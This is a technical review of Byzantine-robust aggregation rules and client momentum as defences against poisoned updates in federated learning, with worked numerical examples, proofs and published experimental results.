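# Robust aggregation and gradient history as defences for federated learning

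## How federated learning works and how a client can corrupt it

Federated learning is a way for many parties to train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. A central server holds the model. The parties, known as clients, train it on their own data and send back only the resulting changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it with phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but often too private to upload. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, reports that Google uses the technique in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in QuickType. It also lists proposals for organisations that cannot share records, such as hospitals and reinsurers.

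The server cannot see the clients' data, so it cannot check whether a client computed its contribution correctly from that data. A single malicious or faulty client can therefore corrupt the model for everyone. Some defences replace the plain average of the clients' contributions with a rule that limits how far a minority of clients can shift the result. Others use gradients from earlier rounds to detect bad contributions or reduce their effect. Both rely on an estimate of what a normal contribution looks like, which is fairly easy to make when honest clients hold similar data and much harder when they do not.

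### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. The server first selects some clients, for instance phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi, and sends them the current model, a long vector of weights wₜ. Each client then improves its own copy by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch b of its examples, computes the gradient of the loss ℓ (the direction in which the error on that batch rises fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

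w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. After a number of such steps client i returns its weights wᵢ, and the server averages what it has received:

wₜ₊₁ = Σᵢ (mᵢ/m) wᵢ

where mᵢ is the number of examples client i holds and m is the total over the clients in the round. The fractions add up to one, so the server gets the same result by adding an average change to the old model: wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σᵢ (mᵢ/m) uᵢ, with uᵢ = wᵢ − wₜ. The vector uᵢ is the client's update.

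In a simpler scheme, which McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD, each client computes a single gradient at wₜ over all its data and sends it to the server, which takes the step. This is equivalent to every client taking one step and the server averaging the results. To reduce communication, federated averaging lets the clients take many steps before they report. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with the images shuffled evenly among clients, FedSGD needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, while federated averaging with 1,200 local steps per round needed 18. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, FedSGD needed 483 rounds and federated averaging needed 173, a much smaller reduction.

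The distinction matters for defence as well as for speed. A gradient measures the slope of a client's loss at the shared model. An update after 1,200 steps sums the slopes at 1,200 different points on a path towards the model that suits that client best. Researchers call this client drift, and some of the methods that correct it also rely on past updates. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) found that long local training increases the variance of the updates. Proofs that assume clients send plain gradients therefore do not automatically apply to systems that send the result of local training.

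### What one client can do to an average

Suppose n clients count equally and the last of them wants the average to equal some vector v of its choosing. It sends

uₙ = n·v − (u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁)

and the average of all n updates is exactly v. With ten clients, if the nine honest values of some weight add up to 9 and the attacker wants an average of −5, it sends −59. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version: no weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights tolerates even one such client. The server could set the attacker's weight to zero, but only if it knew which client that was. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) likewise observes that a single faulty machine can completely skew the average.

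The attacker needs the sum of the other updates, which a real client does not normally see. An estimate is enough, because an error of e in the sum moves the average only e/n from its target. A client that takes part in two successive rounds can subtract the first model from the second to recover the last aggregate change. Several attackers working together can also compute honest updates on their own data and use those as a guide.

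A value of −59 among values near 1 stands out, so most robust rules would ignore or shrink it. A careful attacker accepts less influence per round and sends a value that looks ordinary.

### How an update goes wrong

In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training examples and lets training run as normal. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes variants that range from swapping labels to changing the inputs imperceptibly while the labels stay correct. These changes affect the update only through training, which limits the form the harm can take. In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the update directly and can send any vector. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) notes that modern attacks explicitly optimise this vector to get past common defences.

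Bad updates can occur without an attacker, when machines crash, processes stall or computations return wrong numbers. Blanchard and colleagues, who had ordinary distributed computing in mind, also counted biases in how samples are spread among machines as a cause of failure. Such biases are normal in federated learning, so a defence that treats them as failures will discard honest clients.

Honest training can also become unstable, so a server cannot conclude from erratic updates alone that someone is attacking it. McMahan and colleagues trained a model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a client, and found that very many local passes over the data could make training stall or diverge. Hsu and colleagues found that training error became more volatile as clients' data grew less alike. Learning rates across a roughly hundredfold range worked well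 when the data were nearly identical, but skewed data and few clients per round needed careful tuning.

An attacker can use either poisoned data or manipulated updates to pursue one of two aims. An untargeted attack lowers the model's general accuracy or stops training from converging. A backdoor attack leaves general accuracy mostly intact but plants a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, such as images with a small mark in one corner.

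Much of the theory of robust aggregation concerns only general damage. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, call backdoors orthogonal to the attacks they study. A guarantee about average loss does not rule out a backdoor, because inputs that carry the attacker's mark are rare or absent in the honest data, so a model can fail on all of them while its average loss hardly changes. Ordinary test accuracy misses the failure for the same reason.

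### The standard threat model

Proofs and experiments need a precise definition of the attacker. The usual one comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine participant may send anything, through malice or fault. Of the n clients, f are Byzantine, a fraction δ = f/n. The rest are honest, meaning that they follow the protocol, however unusual their data. The Byzantine clients may collude. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, they also know the server's aggregation rule and every honest update before they choose their own. The server is assumed to be reliable.

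Lesaignoux and colleagues still use much of this model in 2026, with at most half the clients Byzantine, but they no longer assume that the server is honest, and they do not let attackers read honest clients' updates. The limit is one half because, if the attackers equal or outnumber the honest clients and agree among themselves, the server cannot tell from the updates alone which group to trust.

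Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge is deliberately pessimistic. A guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against one who knows less. Experimental results under this assumption are harder to interpret, because the attacker may do more damage than any real client could.

Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the same clients stay Byzantine from the first round to the last. They show that without this assumption, convergence to the optimum is impossible in general. If a different set of clients can be Byzantine in each round, a client's past updates give no information about whether it is Byzantine now. They suggest registering participants in advance to address the related problem of Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many clients.

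Registration is plausible for a group of hospitals. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes this "cross-silo" setting as typically 2 to 100 organisations, each identified by name and able to take part in every round. Its "cross-device" setting has between a million and ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 train in a given round. The server cannot address these devices individually, and each will probably help train a given model only once, so a defence that keeps a record for each client has almost nothing to record. The survey also leaves open what fraction of clients an attacker can reasonably be assumed to control, so experimenters mostly choose the value of δ rather than estimate it.

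### Two reasons why honest updates differ

Honest clients' updates differ even without an attacker, because of gradient noise and heterogeneity. Gradient noise arises because a client computes its gradient on a small random batch, and another batch would have given a somewhat different gradient. The variance of this error is at most σ². Heterogeneity means that clients hold different data, so their gradients differ even when each client uses every example it has. The mean squared distance between the honest clients' true gradients and their average is at most G². *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) uses ζ² in place of G².

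The two add up. Let gᵢ be the gradient that client i computes on a batch, ∇fᵢ its true gradient and ∇f the average of the honest clients' true gradients. The error from sampling is zero on average, so the cross term vanishes and the expected squared distance splits:

E‖gᵢ − ∇f‖² = E‖gᵢ − ∇fᵢ‖² + ‖∇fᵢ − ∇f‖²

The first term is at most σ². The second, averaged over the honest clients, is at most G².

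The practical difference between sampling variance and heterogeneity is that more computation reduces only the variance. Making the batch a hundred times as large cuts the variance to a hundredth, and averaging a client's gradients over several rounds also reduces it, as long as the model changes slowly. But if half the clients have a true gradient of +1 in some coordinate and the other half −1, the two halves will still differ by 2 after any amount of sampling. Karimireddy and colleagues make this point about data split by class, where larger batches did not make the gradients more alike.

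Noise and heterogeneity both spread out the honest updates, which helps an attacker hide. A server has little reason to reject a vector that lies well inside the range of honest updates, so a time-coupled attack repeats a small hidden bias every round. The server can reduce the spread caused by noise, but heterogeneity is a property of the clients.

### How experiments imitate different data

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes several ways clients' data can differ, including the inputs (people's handwriting slants differently), the mix of labels (kangaroos appear mainly in Australian photographs), what a label looks like (parked cars are covered in snow in some places) and the amount of data. Real datasets probably mix all of these. Most artificial ones vary the mix of labels, because researchers can do that with any labelled public dataset.

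The older method sorts the data by label. McMahan and colleagues ordered the 60,000 MNIST training images by digit, cut them into 200 shards of 300 and gave each of 100 clients two shards. Most clients then had images of only two digits, a split that McMahan and colleagues call pathological.

Hsu and colleagues varied continuously how much the mix of classes differed between clients. They drew each client's mix from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to one. A parameter α controls how uneven the shares are: as α grows very large, every client gets the same mix, and as it approaches zero, each client gets a single class. With 100 clients holding 500 images each from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the accuracy of plain federated averaging fell to 30.1% in the most skewed setting, compared with 86.0% for training on the pooled data. No client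 was malicious in these runs, so researchers who add attackers to skewed data have to separate the damage the attackers do from the accuracy already lost without them.

The value α = 0.5 has become common. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) uses it, as does *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), which calls the result severe heterogeneity. But papers define α differently. Hsu and colleagues divide it among the classes, so with ten classes each gets 0.05, whereas *Rethinking LoRA* gives every class the full 0.5.

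With ten classes, the expected probability that two examples drawn at random from one client share a class is 70% under the first convention and 25% under the second, compared with 10% when all clients have the same even mix. For the label-sorted split, with two digits per client, it is about 50%. By this measure, the "severe" split in the 2026 paper is therefore milder than the pathological split of 2016.

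*Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) uses another variant, which divides each class among the clients in Dirichlet proportions, so clients also end up with different amounts of data. It uses values of α as low as 0.001. Accuracy figures from different papers at the same α are comparable only if the papers also split the data by the same formula.

### Where the evidence comes from

Proofs give bounds that hold for every attack the threat model allows, provided that assumptions such as a finite G² are true. Simulations test particular attacks on artificial splits of public data, and the designers of a defence usually choose both the attacks and the splits. Benchmarks run several defences under common conditions. This makes methods easier to compare, which Raj P V and colleagues find hard to do across papers because datasets, splits, attack settings and metrics are so inconsistent.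 Observing deployed systems gives the most direct evidence, but this evidence is the hardest to get. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that most researchers have no access to fleets of real devices.

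## Aggregation rules that look at one round of updates

The simplest way to protect the server is to change the averaging step and leave the rest of training unchanged. The server receives n updates x₁, …, xₙ, applies a robust aggregation rule to them and uses the result to update the model. Most such rules are memoryless, meaning the server keeps no information about a client from one round to the next.

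In a small example that shows how the rules differ, seven clients each send one number: 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 10 and 10. The two clients that send 10 are Byzantine, so f = 2. The five honest values average 1.04, but the plain mean of all seven is 3.6.

### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median treats each weight of the model separately. For each weight, the server sorts the n values it has received and takes the middle one, which is 1.1 in the example.

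The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the remaining n − 2f:

TM = (x₍f₊₁₎ + … + x₍n₋f₎) / (n − 2f)

where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest value. In the example it removes both 10s, but also 0.9 and one of the 1.0s. The average of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 is again 1.1. Both rules end up slightly too high because the attackers are all on one side, so the middle of the seven values lies above the middle of the honest five. The attackers cannot do much more than this. As long as f is less than half of n, the output of either rule stays within the range of the honest values. The trimmed mean requires the server to choose f in advance, and the median does not.

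Rules that work coordinate by coordinate can discard useful updates when clients hold different data. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because each client's data affects a different weight. The median in every coordinate is 0, so the model does not change, although the mean is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

The geometric median avoids this particular failure by treating each update as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to the updates:

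GM = argminᵥ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − v‖

The geometric median of the three vectors above is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and for single numbers it is the ordinary median. It is robust because it minimises the sum of the distances to the updates, so every update pulls with the same force, however far away it is. An attacker therefore gains almost nothing by moving an update from 10 to 1,000. Minimising the sum of squared distances would give the mean, where an update twice as far away pulls twice as hard.

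There is no general formula for the geometric median, so the server approximates it step by step. The usual method, Weiszfeld's algorithm, starts from a guess v and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average in which nearby updates count for more:

v ← Σᵢ (xᵢ / ‖xᵢ − v‖) / Σᵢ (1 / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

The estimate starts at the mean of the seven values, 3.6, then moves to 2.28, 1.58, 1.28 and 1.17 as it approaches 1.1. Zuo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Federated Learning against Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity*, point out that the algorithm does not always converge. One problem is that the formula divides by zero if the estimate lands exactly on an update, which implementations can avoid by setting a minimum distance. In practice the server stops after a few steps. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss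 for Heterogeneous Data*, used ten steps for each iterative rule they tested.

### Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, returns one of the updates unchanged. For each update, the server computes the squared distance to every other update and adds up the n − f − 2 smallest to get a score. It then picks the update with the lowest score. In the example, n − f − 2 is 3, and the scores are 0.06 for the value 0.9, 0.02 for each 1.0, 0.03 for 1.1, 0.09 for 1.2 and about 157 for each 10, so Krum returns 1.0.

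Blanchard and colleagues show that two attackers can defeat a rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others. Suppose the five honest values stay as they are, one attacker sends 100 and the other sends 17.53. The mean of all seven values is now 17.53, and the mean of a set of points always has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server picks the second attacker's update. Krum ignores the most distant updates, so the value of 100 no longer helps the second attacker.

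The guarantee for Krum requires that 2f + 2 < n, that honest updates are drawn independently from one distribution, and that the true gradient is long compared with the noise. For n = 25 and f = 5, the proof requires a gradient more than 11 times as long as the standard deviation of a single honest update. Gradients shrink as a model approaches an optimum, so with a fixed batch size this condition eventually fails.

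*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the limit on f by counting the n − f − 1 nearest neighbours instead of n − f − 2. The rule then tolerates any f below n/2. Later theoretical work mostly analyses this version.

Returning a single update wastes the information in the rest. Multi-Krum uses the same scores but averages the m best-scoring updates. With m = 5 in the example, it averages the five honest values and returns 1.04. Practitioners have long preferred it to Krum, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) write in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that nobody had proved it robust before they did. Their bound improves on Krum's only when m is large enough. With n = 25 and f = 5, their formula requires m to be at least 13.

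Another weakness of distance-based rules is that they can miss a large error in one weight when the model has many weights. If a model has a million weights, and honest updates vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each weight, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 200. An attacker who sends the honest average with one weight wrong by 5 is at a squared distance of only about 125 from each honest update. Krum would select this update over any honest one, although the altered weight is 500 standard deviations off.

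Bulyan, which El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault introduced in 2018, addresses this by adding a check on each coordinate. The server runs Krum repeatedly, each time moving the chosen update out of the pool, until it has selected n − 2f updates. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. An update with one very wrong weight may get through the Krum stage, but the second stage drops that weight's value. However, Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3. With two attackers that means at least 11 clients, so it cannot be used with the seven in the example.

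### Clipping and normalising

Instead of choosing among updates, the server can limit their length. Norm clipping shortens every update longer than a threshold τ and then takes the plain average:

F = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ‖)

With τ = 1.2, both 10s become 1.2 and the average is 1.09. No client can now contribute more than τ/n to the average, but attackers can still shift it. If they send −10 instead, clipping turns each −10 into −1.2 and the average falls to 0.4, whereas the median would be 1.0. The threshold is also hard to set when clients' data differ. A client with unusual data may have a legitimately long update, and a τ low enough to restrain attackers will shorten it too. Centered clipping is a variant that measures length from a reference point rather than from zero.

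Normalisation goes further and gives every update the same length. In the method of Zuo and colleagues, the server divides each update by its own norm and averages the results, weighting each client by how much data it holds. This needs no threshold and takes little computation. In the example, every value becomes 1, and so does the output. The original size of an update no longer affects the output, so the learning rate alone determines how far the model moves.

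Zuo and colleagues prove that their method reaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) if Byzantine clients hold less than half of the data by weight. This neighbourhood grows with the gradient noise and the differences between clients. They also claim exact convergence under "mild conditions", one of which limits how far each client's gradient can differ in direction from the overall gradient. That condition looks demanding for heterogeneous data, because the clients' gradients cancel out at an optimum, and nonzero gradients that cancel out cannot all point in nearly the same direction.

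Normalising also changes the objective that training minimises, even if every client is honest. Suppose each client's loss is half the squared distance from the model w to that client's own best model aᵢ. Its gradient is then w − aᵢ, and if clients count equally, the average of the normalised gradients is zero at the geometric median of the aᵢ rather than at their mean. Normalisation is therefore closer to the median-based rules than it appears from its formula.

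### FLTrust and a clean reference

The rules so far have only the clients' updates to go on. In FLTrust the server also holds a small dataset that it knows to be clean, and computes its own update g₀ from it every round. It gives client i a trust score

cᵢ = max(0, cos(xᵢ, g₀))

where the cosine is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. It then rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes the average, weighted by trust:

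F = Σᵢ cᵢ (‖g₀‖/‖xᵢ‖) xᵢ / Σᵢ cᵢ

An update that points away from g₀ gets no weight, no matter how many clients send it, so this comparison does not depend on an honest majority. The rule is trivial when updates are single numbers. All seven values in the example are positive, so if g₀ is also positive, each one becomes g₀ and the output is the server's own update.

A two-dimensional example shows the weakness. Let g₀ be (1, 0). An honest client whose data produce the update (0, 1) gets a score of zero, while an attacker who sends (1, −1) gets 0.71. How fairly the rule treats honest clients therefore depends on how well the server's data represent theirs, which is hard to ensure because the server in federated learning cannot see those clients' data.

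### A common measure of robustness

Early proofs used different assumptions and different definitions of success, which made the rules hard to compare. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a definition that now serves as a common standard. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄ₛ‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σᵢ∈ₛ ‖xᵢ − x̄ₛ‖²

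where x̄ₛ is the average over S. The left side is the squared error if S is the honest group. The right side is κ times the variance within that group. The inequality has to hold for every possible S because the server does not know which clients are honest. There are no assumptions about where the vectors come from, so the definition covers noise and heterogeneity alike.

In the example, the honest variance is 0.0104. The median's squared error is 0.0036, or 0.35 times the variance. The plain mean's is 6.55, or 630 times the variance, and the attackers could make that ratio as large as they liked. κ is the largest such ratio over all inputs, so a single example gives only a lower bound on it. κ matters for training because the error that remains after many rounds of gradient descent with exact gradients is at most proportional to κG², as Allouah and colleagues prove.

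No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose n = 25 and f = 5, and 20 clients send 0 while five send 1. If the 20 are the honest ones, their variance is zero and a robust rule must return exactly 0. But the server would receive the same 25 numbers if five of the clients that sent 0 were Byzantine and the other 20 clients were honest, so the rule would still return 0. The honest mean would then be 0.25 and the variance 0.1875, giving a squared error of 0.0625, one third of the variance.

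Allouah and colleagues give κ for four rules, and Bareilles and colleagues later tightened the bounds for Krum and added Multi-Krum. The table shows what these results imply for n = 25 and f = 5, where no rule can have a κ below 0.33. The table's lower bounds come from the worst inputs found so far.

| Rule | κ, ignoring constants | Value | Proved upper bound | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
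| Trimmed mean | f/(n−2f) · (1 + f/(n−2f)) | 0.44 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| Krum | 1 + f/(n−2f) | 1.33 | 7.77 | 1.50 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | – | – | 4.43 | 1.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1 + f/(n−2f))² | 1.78 | 7.11 | 1.00 |
| Geometric median | (1 + f/(n−2f))² | 1.78 | 7.11 | 1.00 |

The values without constants put Krum ahead of the medians, but including the constants reverses the order. Krum's value without constants, 1.33, is also below the minimum that Bareilles and colleagues have since proved for it. The proved ranges overlap for these values of n and f, so they do not establish that any rule in the table is better than another. With one attacker among 25 clients, however, the trimmed mean is provably better than Krum and both medians, because its κ is at most 0.27 and theirs is at least 1.

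That gap comes from a simple case in which half of the honest clients send −1, and the other half and all the attackers send +1. The honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1. Even one attacker gives +1 a majority, so Krum and both medians return 1. With 25 clients, of whom five are Byzantine, the trimmed mean returns 0.33. Its error falls as the number of attackers falls, while the error of Krum and the medians stays at 1.

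Multi-Krum does badly on an example that Bareilles and colleagues use for their lower bound. Five honest clients send −1, 15 honest clients send 0 and five attackers send 0.99. The attackers' values are slightly closer to 0 than the −1s are, so Multi-Krum keeps the attackers' values and discards the −1s. It returns about 0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25.

Norm clipping with a fixed threshold has no finite κ. If all the honest clients send 1, their variance is zero and a robust rule has to return 1, but a clipped average still includes the attackers' clipped updates. Normalisation fails the same test because it returns a vector of length at most 1 even if all the honest clients send the same vector of length 2. These methods can still work in training, where the direction of a step may matter more than its exact length, but their guarantees have to be proved separately.

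### Missing the mean with no attacker present

The traditional goal in robust statistics is an estimate that stays bounded when some of the data are bad. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that this is not enough for training, because a bounded estimate can still be poor. They call Krum, Bulyan and the medians "middle-seekers", and show that these rules can fail even when all clients are honest and hold similar data.

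Their simplest example has an odd number of clients, each of which sends +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but Krum, Bulyan and the coordinate-wise median must all return +1 or −1, so they are always off by 1 however many clients there are. With 101 clients, the average is typically off by about 0.1.

If the signs are random noise, these errors change direction from round to round and can partly cancel. Heterogeneous data are worse because the errors can keep the same direction and accumulate. If 51 clients have data that always produce an update of +1 and 50 have data that always produce −1, the median is +1 every round, and the model moves steadily towards the slightly larger group.

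A skewed distribution causes errors even without separate groups. Karimireddy and colleagues consider values of at least 1 with density 3/x⁴, so that most are close to 1 and a few are much larger. The mean is 1.5 but the median is about 1.26, and this difference remains with unlimited data. The trimmed mean is only slightly closer, at about 1.30 with a fifth of the values cut from each end, because it removes the long tail on one side and only ordinary values on the other. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that on some simple convex problems, ordinary distributed training converges but the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum do not reach the optimum, however many clients there are.

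They also demonstrate the problem on MNIST, with half of the data in one class, a quarter in the next and so on. The two largest classes supplied most of the gradients in each round, and gradients from the same class resemble one another, so the robust rules kept choosing from those two. The model learned only those two of the ten classes.

How much this matters depends on the data. Karimireddy and colleagues think median-type rules may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly symmetric, but they advise caution with small batches, imbalanced classes and language tasks. However, larger batches will not remove skew that comes from the clients' own data.

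### Newer rules

Recent designs try to remove attackers while discarding or distorting fewer honest updates. Wang and colleagues use the Huber loss, which grows with the square of distance up to a threshold τ and linearly beyond it. They prove that minimising this loss is equivalent to centered clipping. An attacker's update still influences the result however distant it is, so the output is biased. The bias grows with both the fraction of attackers and the heterogeneity of the data.

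Their alternative is a truncated-quadratic loss, which is x²/2 up to τ and constant beyond it. Once an update is further away than τ, moving it does not change the loss, so it does not pull at all. The server computes the result by repeating

v ← v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v), over the updates with ‖xᵢ − v‖ ≤ τ

until v settles at the average of the updates within reach. The ideal τ depends on the honest mean and variance, which the server does not know. Wang and colleagues estimate the mean with the coordinate-wise median and the spread with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. In the example with seven clients, the median is 1.1 and the median absolute deviation is 0.1, which gives an estimated variance of 0.01, close to the true 0.0104. The procedure ends at 1.075. It excludes both attackers, but also the honest value of 0.9, which lies just outside the threshold.

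Wang and colleagues derive the same κ for this rule and its predecessor, 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1−δ))), so the proved κ is no reason to expect this rule to be better. When a fifth of the clients are Byzantine, κ is 4.0, higher than the 2.67 for the trimmed mean.

The evidence for it is mainly experimental. Wang and colleagues tested it on MNIST with 20 clients, six of them Byzantine. They distributed 30% of the images evenly and the rest in order of label. Its lowest accuracy across six attacks was 92.1%. Each of the six other rules fell to about 10%, no better than guessing, under at least one attack.

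The choice of attacks probably helped the truncated-quadratic rule. None of the six was designed to defeat it, and Wang and colleagues scaled up one attack so that its vectors were several times as long as the honest average, where earlier work had used a tenth of that average. Longer vectors are easier for a rule that discards distant updates to handle. The Huber rule did better under an attack that hides small changes among the honest updates. With seven attackers and half of the images sorted by label, it reached 94.3%, compared with 91.5% for the truncated-quadratic rule.

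The server must also supply a value for f. Overestimating it weakens the guarantee, but Wang and colleagues warn that underestimating it can make training diverge. They suggest assuming the largest number the rule can tolerate, which would be nine of 20 clients.

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, object to a different feature of existing rules, namely that the updates which survive all count equally. If the surviving clients happen to have few examples of some class, equal weights will neglect it. Their method, FedLAW, therefore learns the weights w₁, …, wₙ together with the model θ:

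minimise Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(θ) over θ and w

Here fᵢ is client i's loss. The weights add up to one, none exceeds a cap t, and at most s of them are above zero. If s = n − f and t = 1/(n − f), the server must choose n − f clients and weight them equally. A higher cap lets the server weight some clients more than others.

In each round the clients send gradients, and the server combines them using the current client weights to compute a trial model. The clients then report their losses and gradients at the trial model. A client's weight goes up if its original gradient agrees with the weighted average of the new gradients, and down in proportion to the loss it reports. The server keeps the s largest weights, adjusts them to satisfy the cap and uses them to update the actual model. If a malicious update has pushed the trial model the wrong way, honest gradients there will point against that update, and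 the malicious client's weight will fall. The method requires a second exchange of messages per step, and it is not strictly memoryless because the weights carry over between rounds. In a run on MNIST with ten clients, 40% of them malicious, the honest clients' weights soon settled while the malicious clients' weights stayed low.

The objective may not treat unusual clients as Parsa and colleagues want. Choosing weights to minimise the weighted sum of losses favours clients with low losses. An honest client with rare or difficult data tends to have a high loss, so it may lose weight even though the model has the most to learn from it. A Byzantine client can gain weight by reporting a low loss that it never measured. The cap limits both effects, but only by moving the weights back towards equality.

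## Why rules without memory fail, and how momentum helps

A memoryless rule limits the damage in a single round, but training runs for thousands of rounds, and an attacker can push in the same direction in all of them. Suppose the noise in the aggregate has a standard deviation of 0.2 per round and the attackers add a bias of 0.05. The bias would go unnoticed in one round, but over 1,000 rounds it adds up to 50, while the noise adds up to only about 6.3 because most of it cancels.

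In practice the drift eventually stops. If the loss near the optimum is μx²/2, where x is the distance from the optimum and μ measures how sharply the loss curves, the honest gradient is μx. A constant bias b pushes the model away from the optimum until the honest gradient balances it, at a distance of b/μ, which is larger when the loss is flatter. The loss there is b²/(2μ) above the minimum, and further training does not reduce it.

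### Two time-coupled attacks

"A Little Is Enough" (ALIE) (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) hides the bias inside the spread of the honest updates. In each coordinate, every attacker sends the honest mean minus z standard deviations. The attackers choose z so that a few honest values are even lower than theirs. With 25 clients, 11 of them Byzantine, they need two lower honest values to make a majority of 13. If the noise is normal, two of the 14 honest values typically lie more than about 1.07 standard deviations below the mean. If z is just under 1.07, the coordinate-wise median therefore tends to equal the attackers' value.

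In inner-product manipulation (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2020), each attacker sends the honest average multiplied by a small negative number such as −0.1. With 14 honest clients and 11 attackers, plain averaging still gives an update that points the right way, at 52% of the honest average's length. Krum and the medians are more vulnerable. When the noise is much larger than the average gradient, the honest updates scatter widely around a point near zero. The attackers' vectors lie close to that point, so a rule that favours central values may choose them and move the model backwards.

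### Why no memoryless rule can fix this

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a better rule for combining one round's updates would not solve the problem. Their theorem covers every permutation-invariant algorithm, meaning one whose output stays the same if someone shuffles the clients' identities separately in each round. All memoryless rules have this property. For any such algorithm there is a strongly convex problem on which the expected error after t rounds satisfies

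E[f(xₜ)] − f* ≥ C · δσ²/μ

where f* is the lowest possible loss and C is a fixed constant. The clients all hold the same kind of data here, so the error comes from gradient noise alone.

The proof constructs two problems that look identical to the server but have different optima. Take 100 clients, with μ and σ both equal to 1. In the first problem, every client is honest, and its gradient at x is x − 5 with probability 4% and x otherwise. The average gradient is x − 0.2, so the optimum is 0.2. In the second problem, 24 clients are Byzantine and the honest clients always send x, so the optimum is 0. The Byzantine clients imitate the noise of the first problem by having about four of them send x − 5 in each round while the others send x.

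The server receives the same mixture of values in both problems, so if it ignores which client sent each value, it must give the same answer to both. The best compromise is 0.1, which misses each optimum by 0.1 and leaves an excess loss of 0.005.

The server could tell the two problems apart if it knew which client sent each gradient. After 100 rounds of the first problem, each client has sent x − 5 about four times. In the second, the 24 Byzantine clients have sent it about 17 times each and the other 76 have never sent it. This difference depends on the same clients staying Byzantine throughout. If the attacker could corrupt a new random set every round, the individual histories would match too.

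The theorem requires at least 4(1 + log t) Byzantine clients for a run of t rounds, so longer runs need more clients. For 10,000 rounds with a fifth of the clients Byzantine, that means at least 205 clients in total. Most experiments use fewer, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, although the attacks still work in many of them.

Storing only past aggregates is not enough, because shuffling the client identities leaves every aggregate unchanged, so the server is still permutation-invariant. The server could instead keep a record of each client and use it to score that client. Client momentum uses the same information more simply, because each client keeps a running average of its own gradients.

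### Client momentum

Each honest client keeps a vector mᵢ. In every round it computes a gradient gᵢ at the model it has just received, updates the vector and sends it to the server:

mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ

The server applies a robust rule to the vectors and takes a step of length η against the result. In each vector, the latest gradient has weight 1 − β, the one before it (1 − β)β, the one before that (1 − β)β², and so on, where the momentum parameter β is between 0 and 1. Each vector is therefore an average over roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds, which is ten rounds for β = 0.9 and a hundred for β = 0.99.

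Honest noise is independent from round to round, so averaging shrinks it. If the true gradient does not change, the variance of mᵢ settles at

σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β)

A bias that an attacker repeats every round does not shrink. Suppose 20 honest clients have a true gradient of 1 with noise of standard deviation 1, and five attackers all send values 0.5 too low. Without momentum, the attackers are only half a standard deviation from the honest mean. The table shows the effect of increasing β, and its last column gives the average error if the server takes the median.

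| β | Standard deviation of honest vectors | Attackers' distance in standard deviations | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 2.2 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 7.1 | 0.02 |

The plain mean would be off by 0.1 in every row, so the median without momentum is worse than no defence against this attack.

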